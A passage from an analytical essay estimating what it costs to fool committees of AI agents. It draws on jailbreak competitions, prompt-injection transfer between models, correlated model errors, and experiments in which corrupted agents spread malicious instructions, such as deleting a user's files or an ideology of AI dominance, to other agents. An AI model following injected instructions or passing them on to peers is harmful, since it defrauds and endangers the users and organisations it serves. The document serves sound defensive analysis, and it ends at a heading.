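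Dividing the prize money by the number of successes gives less than $3 per success in the first competition and less than $5 in the second. These figures underestimate what a criminal would have to pay, since most of the labour went unrewarded and many successes repeated an earlier idea. Prize money per success also doesn't estimate F for a model that almost nobody could break. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so the competition gives no price for the other 24.

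Attack success rates can also hide how much effort the attacks took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the whole budget. It proposes subtracting a penalty for each extra query, but with the settings in its experiments, a success still scores at least 0.8 out of 1 however many queries it took. Rates at several budgets are more informative. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong injections, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. As with Claude Opus 4.6, success rises much more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same chance. Newer models have done better on Gray Swan's tests, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that Mythos 5 had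 the best result yet on one of them.

Buyers' offers give another way to estimate F. In July 2026 OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* also covers text that reliably hijacks a user's agent, and the programme's top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Offers for attacks on ordinary software can be much higher. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, cites one of up to $7 million for a complete attack on Apple's iOS. If somebody claims a reward, the search probably cost less than the reward. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because people who could earn it may have better-paid work, and the company sets the amount partly according to how much harm it fears.

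### Why these figures are upper bounds

If someone finds an attack for $278, the cheapest attack costs at most that much, but a search can't establish a minimum in the same way. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports a jailbreak method that needs 7.9 queries per success on average, while an earlier method with a similar success rate needed 40 to 50. An estimate of F based on the earlier method would have been about five times too high for an attacker who knew the newer one.

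The $14,200 that Timm and colleagues give for the stronger models applies only to an attacker who draws at random from their pool, so it isn't a general lower bound. When an experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. None of the hand-picked combinations was a universal jailbreak for either of the two stronger models. But the study left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and UK AISI announced in February 2026 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

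AI tools lower F further by automating the search for attacks. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly revised a program that writes jailbreaks, tested each version and kept the improvements. The run cost $116, took about 15 hours and produced two sets of 200 prompts. One set, developed against four models, beat the strongest existing set by an average of 17 percentage points on models not used in the search, so the attacker didn't have to pay for another search to attack those models.

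If such tools cut F from $10,000 to $100 in the example with 1,000 agents, the cost with a single shared protection falls from $11,000 to $1,100. Delivery now makes up most of the cost, so the total rises almost in proportion to the number of agents, though it starts very low. Giving every agent its own protection would still make the attack about ninety times as expensive as with shared protection, but the total would be $101,000, down from about $10 million. lucavauda argues that when attack costs fall by a factor of a thousand, choosing the right target matters less than making enough attempts. That would weaken the protection that Florêncio and Herley saw in the sum of efforts, because that protection depends on attackers being unable to afford to attack most of their targets.

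Defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses first. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models attacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. It finds that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first, because they can exploit gaps in the defence, but defenders benefit once investment is high enough. The 40-fold rise in effort that AISI measured would be expected if developers of the best-defended models were moving towards the level of investment that favours defenders. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 shows that some other developers have not done the same.

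### How well attacks transfer

The two competitions and the website experiment tested whether an attack on one model works on others. In the 2025 competition, attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on the less resistant ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One participant's text, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on models from two other companies. The organisers collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models. Ten attempts were enough to cause a violation in nearly every scenario for most models, including two that had not been in the competition.

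Dziemian and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although 25% to 64% of them worked on other weak models.

An attack didn't always work a second time, even on the model it had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on a repeat was 50% or more. An attack on Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore work on a rival model about as reliably as on Opus itself. If each delivery succeeds half the time and the attacker can retry, each agent takes two deliveries on average, which raises the total cost to dF + 2nm. With m at $1, the retries add an average of only $1 per agent.

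Dziemian and colleagues also looked for families of nearly identical attacks. The largest contained 63 texts, all from one participant, and succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. One person's idea therefore got past protections that several companies had built separately. But those models and scenarios make 189 possible pairings, and 63 texts can account for at most a third of them. The result doesn't show that a single text would have worked on all nine models, which is what someone attacking a mixed committee would need.

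The competition figures may overstate transfer. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so the resulting attacks were partly selected for working on many models. A few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and effort was uneven across models and scenarios. Participants also saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as upper bounds on what a single-turn attack would achieve in real use.

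The test by Korgul and colleagues is less vulnerable to the first of these problems because every model faced the same fixed set of injections. They combined 18 ordinary tasks with 35 templates and gave all 630 combinations to agents based on six models. GPT-5 followed the fewest injections (13%) and DeepSeek-R1 followed the most (43%). Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, ranging from 73.8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 90% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others only 39.1% of the time.

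Part of that contrast arises because far more injections worked on DeepSeek-R1 (273) than on GPT-5 (80). About 71 worked on both, which is 89% of the GPT-5 group but only 26% of the DeepSeek-R1 group. Even if every injection that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, the second figure could not have exceeded 29%. It is more informative to compare these overlaps with each model's usual failure rate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed 20% of all the injections but 90% of those that worked on GPT-5, so the same injections were hard for both models to resist.

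Some of the overlap may come from how agents treat buttons, or from which tasks lead them to read the planted text, rather than from the wording. Each website had a fixed place for the injection, and each set of tasks used either a button or a link. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes against GPT-5. An attacker can exploit this kind of weakness just as well, but the result doesn't show that persuasive wording alone carries over at 82.5%. Korgul and colleagues also ran the full set only once, though three runs on a sample of 120 tasks differed by less than 3%.

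### When one search covers the rest

Korgul and colleagues describe the attacks that beat the strongest model as an approximate subset of those that beat the weaker ones. If the subset were exact, the attacks would be nested, so any attack that beats a given model would also beat every weaker one. Suppose finding an attack costs F₁ for the weakest protection, F₂ for the next, and so on up to F_d for the strongest. If each protection requires a separate attack, beating all of them costs F₁ + F₂ + … + F_d. With nested attacks, one search against the strongest protection is enough, so the total falls to F_d.

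Real attacks don't nest perfectly, but the saving can still be large. Suppose an attack on GPT-5 costs $10,000 to find and one on each of the other five models costs $2,000. Six separate searches would cost $20,000. If the GPT-5 attack has an 82.5% chance of working on each of the others, on average fewer than one of the five needs its own search, and the expected total is $11,750. Starting with DeepSeek-R1 would save less, because its attacks transfer poorly. If every model they missed needed its own search, the expected total would be about $14,000.

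The effect on a vote is greater, because an attacker who needs k agents can ignore the most resistant ones. With nested attacks, the search costs only as much as finding an attack that works on the k-th cheapest agent, since that attack also works on all the cheaper ones. Take again the company whose agents' costs are spread evenly at random between $0 and $100, and assume that delivery is free.

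| Agents the attacker needs | 9 agents, separate attacks | 9 agents, nested attacks | 99 agents, separate attacks | 99 agents, nested attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any five | $150 | $50 | $15 | $5 |
| A majority (5 or 50) | $150 | $50 | $1,275 | $50 |
| All | $450 | $90 | $4,950 | $99 |

With nested attacks, corrupting a majority of ninety-nine agents costs no more than corrupting a majority of nine. The attacker only has to pay to corrupt the agent with median resistance, and adding agents of the same kind doesn't raise that cost. Requiring unanimity raises the cost a little, but never above the $100 needed to corrupt the most resistant agent the company could have.

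One very resistant agent whose approval is always required therefore protects a company that expects nested attacks better than ninety weaker ones. If that agent costs $14,200 to fool and the others cost $58 each, the fraudster pays about $14,200 whether there are nine agents or ninety-nine. The weaker agents add to the search cost only where their weaknesses differ from the strong agent's, as with the roughly one injection in six that beat GPT-5 but failed on another model.

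## How often do AI agents fail together?

If a false invoice has a 10% chance of fooling each agent, a fraudster needs about 1,120 invoices to fool a majority of nine agents, assuming the agents fail independently. Researchers have tested this assumption on ordinary software since the 1980s and on language models more recently, and have usually found it false.

### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

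In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

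Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had separately made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Other versions contained unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. On average, votes among three versions still failed far less often than single versions, but the improvement was much smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently.

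Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier how this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Their model gives each input a difficulty θ, the probability that a newly written version will fail on it. On any given input, the versions fail independently. The chance that one version fails on a random input is the average of θ, and the chance that two both fail is the average of θ². The average of θ² equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ, so whenever some inputs are harder than others, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent across random inputs.

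Suppose each of the nine payment agents errs on 1% of invoices. If the errors all fall on the hardest 2% of invoices, where each agent has a 50% chance of erring, any two agents err together on 0.5% of all invoices. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 0.01%. A majority of the nine errs on half of the hard invoices, or 1% of all invoices, so the vote is no more reliable than a single agent. If the errors are spread over 10% of invoices, where each agent has a 10% chance of erring, the majority errs on only about one invoice in 11,000. Each agent's error rate is the same in both cases, so the company could not tell which case it was in by testing the agents one at a time.

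### How to calculate joint failure

Safety engineers often use a shared-cause, or beta-factor, model. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures come from causes that make every component fail at once, and that the rest are independent. Suppose each agent fails on 1% of invoices and a tenth of those failures are shared. Three agents then fail together about once in 1,000 invoices, compared with once in a million if all their failures were independent. Almost all the joint failures come from shared causes, because the agents' independent failures coincide less than once in a million invoices.

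Adding agents barely improves on this. A majority of three fails on about 0.12% of invoices, and a majority of nine or ninety-nine on 0.1%. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, point out that the program that combines the answers can also fail. If it failed on one invoice in 1,000, the failure rate for nine agents would double to 0.2%, and no number of extra agents could bring it below 0.1%. It is hard to know what fraction of failures is shared. Tunctürk and colleagues don't estimate that fraction, but test how much their results change as it goes from zero to one.

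Individual failure rates limit how often agents can fail together, however dependent their failures are. Three agents can't all fail more often than the most reliable of them does, so if each fails on 1% of invoices, the joint rate is between zero and 1%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. They would both accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent, but could both accept as many as 5%.

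A similar limit applies to votes. If nine agents each fail on 1% of invoices, they produce a total of nine failures per hundred invoices. A wrong majority requires at least five failures on the same invoice, so at most 1.8% of invoices can end in a wrong majority, almost twice the failure rate of a single agent.

Such bounds are often too wide to be useful. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that if four agents in a chain each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed rate at which all four succeed is zero. Also measuring how often agents succeed together narrows the range. In a test of four agents on 717 tasks, the success rates of single agents and pairs were enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all four succeed at least 24.6% of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%. The observed rate was 53.3%.

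Researchers also summarise dependence as an effective number of votes. If N votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, the same as an average of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent votes. Nine agents with a correlation of 0.4 therefore count as 9/4.2, or about two, independent votes. Adding more such agents can never raise the effective number above 1/r, or 2.5.

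This figure describes the variance of a vote, not the cost of attacking it. A fraudster can't win a vote of nine agents by corrupting two, because approval still takes five votes. Finding a way to corrupt five agents may take one search or five, depending on the agents' protections, which the formula leaves out.

The effective number of votes also doesn't show how often all the agents fail at once. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, for three or more models, this rate can't be calculated from pairs alone. Suppose two agents each err on half of all cases, independently, and a third errs only when exactly one of them does. Any two of the three appear independent, yet all three never err together. If the third instead errs only when the first two are both right or both wrong, every pair still appears independent, but all three err together in a quarter of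 cases.

### Copies of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured joint failure in pairs of agents that worked in sequence. They set 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a watchlist, and scored the results with ordinary code. When both agents ran on the same small model, Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If these failures were independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the 2,418 tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177, or 90.0%.

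The second agent worked from the first one's output, so mistakes passed along the chain may explain part of this overlap, but they can't explain all of it. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested groups of three agents that never saw each other's work, and two copies of the same model still failed together on 83% of the tasks that either copy failed.

Asking one model repeatedly can be even less useful. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is correct. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores that lead a model to vote one way or the other, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. For repeated answers from one model, the median correlation was 1.00. Taking a majority of three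 such answers brought almost no improvement.

### Different models

Using a different model for the second agent reduces joint failures, but the agents still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent's model with either a smaller model from the same company, Mistral, or Google's Gemma 3. The share of failed tasks on which both agents failed fell from 90.0% to 73.6% with the smaller Mistral model and to 79.5% with Gemma 3. The smaller Mistral model failed much more often on its own, which lowers its percentage, so these figures don't show that changing company made the overlap worse. On a measure less sensitive to such differences, both replacements reduced the association between the agents' failures, and changing company made no significant difference.

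The experiment tried only one replacement of each kind, so it is weak evidence about vendors in general. The models were also small and failed often. In a further test, the first agent ran on a stronger model, Grok 4.5, and failed on 1.7% of tasks. The second agent, which now had better work to build on, failed on 5.9%. Both failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, or 29% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. The stronger model made joint failures much rarer, but there were still far more than the roughly two expected if the agents failed independently.

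*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one set of questions they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But whatever its cause, this agreement matters when models vote among several options, because wrong votes are more likely to form a majority if they are all for the same answer.

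Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. An organization that picks the nine best models on the market may therefore get agents that make few mistakes but tend to make the same ones.

They also simulated employers who use language models to rank job applicants. Each employer interviews the top quarter of its list, so if 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. This suggests that a second opinion from another model may add little, although not all of the agreement is shared error, since good models should all reject an unsuitable applicant.

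Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared error. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

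How often two models err together depends on their individual error rates as well as the correlation between their errors. If both have error rate p and the correlation is r, they err together at a rate of p² + rp(1 − p). With p at 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving p while leaving r at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate model from the same family can therefore be a better check than a less accurate one from another family.

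### Panels in which every model is wrong

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In each of the three most correlated pairs of models, the two models came from different companies.

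The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. This ambiguity can't fully explain the models' shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 votes on another task with fixed answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

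Kohli also tested whether shared difficulty could explain the result, by simulating judges that had different error rates on easy and hard items but otherwise voted independently. The simulation accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. But the test measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, whereas in Eckhardt and Lee's model an input is difficult if new versions are likely to fail on it. Some sentences may be easy for people but hard for nearly every language model, so the result doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

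Chen found a similar pattern in a much larger group. All 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). The models came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. No voting rule that picks one of the models' answers could score above 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on the correlation between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of the problems. Its predictions were accurate for groups of two and became steadily worse as the group grew. The size of the gap is uncertain because all 67 failed on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake.

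How often every model failed also depended on the form of the question. Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered wrongly by every model. When the models had to answer 79 of these questions without seeing the options, there were ten that every model got wrong. With only a few options, at least one model in a large group will probably guess correctly. An approve-or-reject vote on payments has only two options, so all the agents may rarely be wrong together. But a fraudster needs only five of the nine agents to approve the payment, even if the other four guess correctly.

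### When combining agents helps

Voting often improves on the average agent but not on the best one. The table compares votes with the best single model in three studies. In one, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three models decided how 1,189 bets on real events should be settled. In another, Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read a regulator's web pages on nine chemicals and list the official hazard warnings, repeating each task ten times.

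| Study and task | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relation between two sentences, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, relation between two sentences, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, more plausible explanation | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Kohli, better of two responses | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Kota, settling bets | 82.4% | 82.9% |
| Tunctürk and colleagues, hazard warnings | 100% | 98.9% |

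The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. A company that doesn't know which model will do best may reasonably prefer a vote. In the chemical study, the weakest model failed in 30 of its 90 runs and the middle one in 7 of 87. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures. It failed in one of 90 runs, when one model was unavailable, leaving two to agree. The study covered only nine chemicals, so it provides little evidence about other tasks.

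In Kota's study, the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised accuracy slightly, to 83.4%. Letting the models read each other's arguments and reconsider lowered accuracy to 76.1%, because confident but mistaken models talked others out of correct answers. All three models also worked from the same search results, so some of their shared errors may have come from poor evidence, which a fourth model reading the same pages could not have fixed.

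*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from combining agents. On four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, single small models averaged 45% when they answered directly and 49% when they reasoned step by step. Groups that exchanged ideas and then voted averaged about 56%. A vote among repeated answers from one agent reached 53%, so most of this gain didn't require a group. Repeated answers helped much less in Li and Hai's tests, perhaps because a yes-or-no judgement tends to come out the same each time, whereas a long calculation can go wrong in many ways.

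Yang and colleagues gained about three more points by having another model examine the steps where the agents' reasoning diverged. On one set of school mathematics problems, this model picked the right answer in 65% of the cases where a minority of agents was right but the majority vote was wrong.

The quality of the models matters too. Chen tried every trio from a pool of 15 models. On a hard test, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. When the three models were similarly accurate, however, combining their answers beat combining three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. On a mathematics test, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

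Li and Hai reduced expected losses by 15.7% compared with requiring a simple majority, without changing the agents. They chose the number of approvals required based on how often each model erred, how serious each kind of mistake was and how correlated the errors were. About four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for the first two factors, and the rest came from accounting for correlation.

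### What honest mistakes reveal about attacks

If agents share even a small fraction of their failures, a large group can lose the exponential protection it appears to offer. The fraudster's false invoices each have a 10% chance of fooling any one agent. If a tenth of those failures are shared by all the agents, one invoice in a hundred fools every agent. The fraudster then needs about 95 invoices on average to win a majority of nine agents, instead of the 1,120 needed if failures were independent, and about 100 instead of 3 × 10²³ to win a majority of ninety-nine. Beyond a handful of agents, adding more barely increases the number of invoices needed, because almost all of the fraudster's successes come from shared failures.

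This calculation assumes a fraudster who sends ordinary false invoices. A more capable attacker searches for an input that exploits a weakness the agents share. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, this attacker looks for the inputs where θ is highest, whereas tests on ordinary inputs measure the averages of θ and θ².

Tests can therefore show very few joint failures even when an attack on all the agents would be cheap. Suppose a certain sentence makes every agent approve an invoice, but no honest supplier would write it. The company could process a million ordinary invoices without a joint failure. It could then correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three in a million ordinary invoices fool all the agents. But a fraudster who had found the sentence could get every invoice approved.

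None of the language-model studies described here involved an attacker who searched in this way. Li and Hai came closest, because they planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and bugs in working programs, then asked the models to judge them. But they didn't select the errors the models were most likely to miss, so their correlations may understate how often the models would fail together under attack.

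Correlated mistakes don't prove that an attack would be cheap. Sixty-seven models may all fail a mathematics problem because none of them can solve it, but that wouldn't help an attacker get a false invoice approved. An attacker usually needs a particular wrong result, whereas most of these studies count any error. Kim and colleagues' finding that models often choose the same wrong answer is more relevant, since it suggests that the same input can lead different models to the same error. The most direct evidence is still the success of attacks that transfer from one model to another.

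The difference between mistakes and attacks also affects how much a company can trust agreement among its agents. In Kota's study, the models were unanimous and most confident on 47% of bets, and they were right on 97.9% of those, so Kota suggests settling them automatically and sending the rest to people. That works well when errors are accidental, because difficult cases tend to divide the models. An attack that fools all three models would produce a confident, unanimous answer, and the bet would be settled without human review.

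Unanimous approval can be a warning sign. Li and Hai show that it may be weaker evidence that a case is good if agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Suppose nine agents judge genuine invoices independently and each approves 90% of them. A genuine invoice then gets all nine approvals only 39% of the time. But if the agents share a base model and an injected text works on it every time, all nine approve every false invoice that contains the text.

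## Can corrupted agents corrupt the others?

An attacker can reach some agents through others if the agents read one another's messages. Suppose the company's nine payment agents exchange notes about suppliers before they vote. A fraudster who corrupts one of them can use it to send false notes or planted instructions to the other eight. The corrupted agent does part of the fraudster's work, so the next agent costs less to corrupt than it would have without that help. Cost independence can therefore fail even if all nine agents run on different base models and hold different keys.

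Communication between agents also gives an attacker access to agents it can't contact directly. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that outsiders can contact only a small fraction of the agents in an organisation, so an attacker may need those agents to influence colleagues with more authority. A payment agent that never reads outside email is hard to attack by email, but it is easier to attack that way if it trusts summaries from an agent that does read it.

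### A simple model of spread

If each corrupted agent corrupts R others on average, one initial corruption leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the total is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), so an attacker who wants k corrupted agents needs about k(1 − R) initial corruptions. Reaching 100 agents takes 50 initial corruptions when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. At $1,000 each, the cost falls from $100,000 without spread to $50,000 or $10,000. The cost still doubles whenever k doubles, so the simple argument is right that cost rises with the number of agents, but it may overstate the amount tenfold.

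If R is above 1, each round of corruption tends to be larger than the last, and the spread continues until few uncorrupted agents are left, so the attacker only has to start it. If R is 2 and the number of others each agent corrupts varies randomly, spread from a single agent dies out about 20% of the time, and spread from three agents less than 1% of the time. Three initial corruptions would then be enough for a thousand agents or a million.

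R can depend on the size of the group. If a corrupted agent has a 5% chance of corrupting each other agent, R is 0.4 in a group of nine and 4.9 in a group of ninety-nine. A fraudster who needs a majority would have to corrupt about four of the nine agents directly, but corrupting one of the ninety-nine would almost always be enough, so adding agents makes the attack cheaper. But if each agent can message only ten others, R stays at 0.5 as the group grows, and the cost rises with the number of agents needed.

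### What the model leaves out

For the group of nine, the formula gives 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3 initial corruptions rather than four, because it assumes an unlimited supply of uncorrupted agents, whereas corrupted agents in a small group soon waste attempts on one another. The formula also gives only an average. With R at 0.9, an initial corruption leads to ten corrupted agents on average, but about 41% of initial corruptions spread to no other agent, and a few large outbreaks account for much of the total.

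Owners may notice corrupted agents and reset them, which lowers R by giving each one less time to reach others. Agents also differ in resistance, so the spread may stop at agents built on a different base model. A message that each agent repeats in its own words may change until it no longer persuades anyone. And the attacker may need one particular agent, such as the one that combines the others' answers, rather than any k of them.

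The model also treats each agent's chance of corruption as fixed, but it may depend on how many others already agree. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports simulations with 50 agents that tended to side with the majority they perceived. A few adversarial agents could push the population past a tipping point, and it stayed there after they stopped. An attacker would then only need to get such a group to the tipping point, and the remaining agents would follow without further effort. Measuring R while nearly all the agents are honest could therefore understate the risk.

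### How far corruption spreads in experiments

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigne-Lefebvre, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) gave an early demonstration of one corrupted agent corrupting others. It simulated agents working together on shared objectives, in a setting that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe as a chemical plant, and let an attacker control one of them. Malicious instructions spread from agent to agent over several steps, so the attacker could steer the system through agents it had never contacted.

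Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested spread on software that people actually use. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal AI agent that can handle files and send messages, and more than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. On an isolated network, a corrupted agent had up to three attempts to corrupt another. A trial counted as a success only if the victim kept the malicious instructions, carried them out after a restart and included them in its later messages. Over 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded. The rate depended heavily on the base model:

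| Base model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The extra attempts took the attacker almost no effort, because the corrupted agent made them by itself. Some agents also passed on the malicious instructions without carrying them out. On Kimi-K2.5, the victim carried out the instructions in 48% of trials but passed them on in 55%. A company that only checks whether its agents carry out malicious instructions would miss the ones that only pass them on.

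Zhang and colleagues then followed chains of up to five steps. Chains averaged 3.0 steps when each agent had to write out the instructions itself, because the wording grew vaguer and less commanding as agents passed it along. They averaged more than four steps when agents could pass on a link or a software add-on, which stayed the same at every step.

Zhang and colleagues estimate R by multiplying the success rate by five, which gives 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5. They measured the success rates but assumed that each agent meets five peers in a round of interaction. If an agent met only one new peer before its owner reset it, R could not exceed 0.84, even for MiniMax. If it met five peers a round and stayed corrupted for many rounds, R would be far higher than 4.2. Zhang and colleagues project that even if owners cleaned half of all corrupted agents every round, between 37%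 and 58% of agents would be corrupted at any time.

The same figures give an estimate of how much a mixture of models could help. If R is 4.2 among vulnerable agents, the spread dies out once more than 76% of the agents that each agent meets are immune. If R is 2.0, the threshold is 50%. None of the five models tested was immune, and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Papadopoulos and colleagues did test models from those companies, and found more resistance. They looked for ideas that agents would adopt and pass on through ordinary conversation. To find them, they had a language model revise messages over many generations and kept those that spread best. In one experiment, six agents worked on a coding project, and one started with the harmful ideology that AI systems should dominate people. The ideology spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among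 those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more widely. Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the first agent could message only one other agent, which had to pass it on.

In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had saved from the conversation in files. Corrupted agents asked the others to perform an action, such as planting an advertisement or deleting a user's files, and to pass the request on. The first agent corrupted 61% of those it met. Agents corrupted later succeeded about half the time on average, so each would need to meet more than two others for the corruption to keep spreading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. GPT-5.4 had resisted the harmful ideology but was about as susceptible here as Claude Haiku 4.5, so resistance to one kind of message is weak evidence of resistance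 to another.

Spreading a message was also harder in more realistic conditions. On a simulated social network, where agents saw unrelated posts and trusted strangers less, the same search found no message that spread well. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

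### How easily defenders can stop the spread

In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, adding a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded corrupted ones to remove the harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited" and relatively easy to defend against. For agents with enough contacts, the warning lowered the model's R from above 1 to nearly zero.

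Peigne-Lefebvre and colleagues tested four such defences: two kinds of general safety instruction and two "vaccines", which gave agents false memories of having handled malicious messages safely. All four reduced the spread, but they tended to make the agents cooperate less well. An agent that distrusts other agents also ignores some of their good advice. So a company that runs many agents to get more work done may lose part of that benefit by making them resistant.

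*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that corruption spread in a way that was harder to stop. In its experiments, an agent with a harmful goal left notes in memory that later agents inherited. The goal could survive 100 unrelated sessions and pass to more capable models. When Claude Opus audited the agents, the transmission rate fell from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory still left it at 11%, because agents passed the goal on through other files. If each agent that read those files faced an 11% risk, the spread would sustain itself once each corrupted agent's files reached more than nine other agents.

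OpenClaw has a built-in sandbox that restricts what an agent can change. The sandbox stopped the attack completely in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but none of the public OpenClaw configurations they examined had enabled the controls needed to stop the spread.

### When honest agents outweigh an attacker

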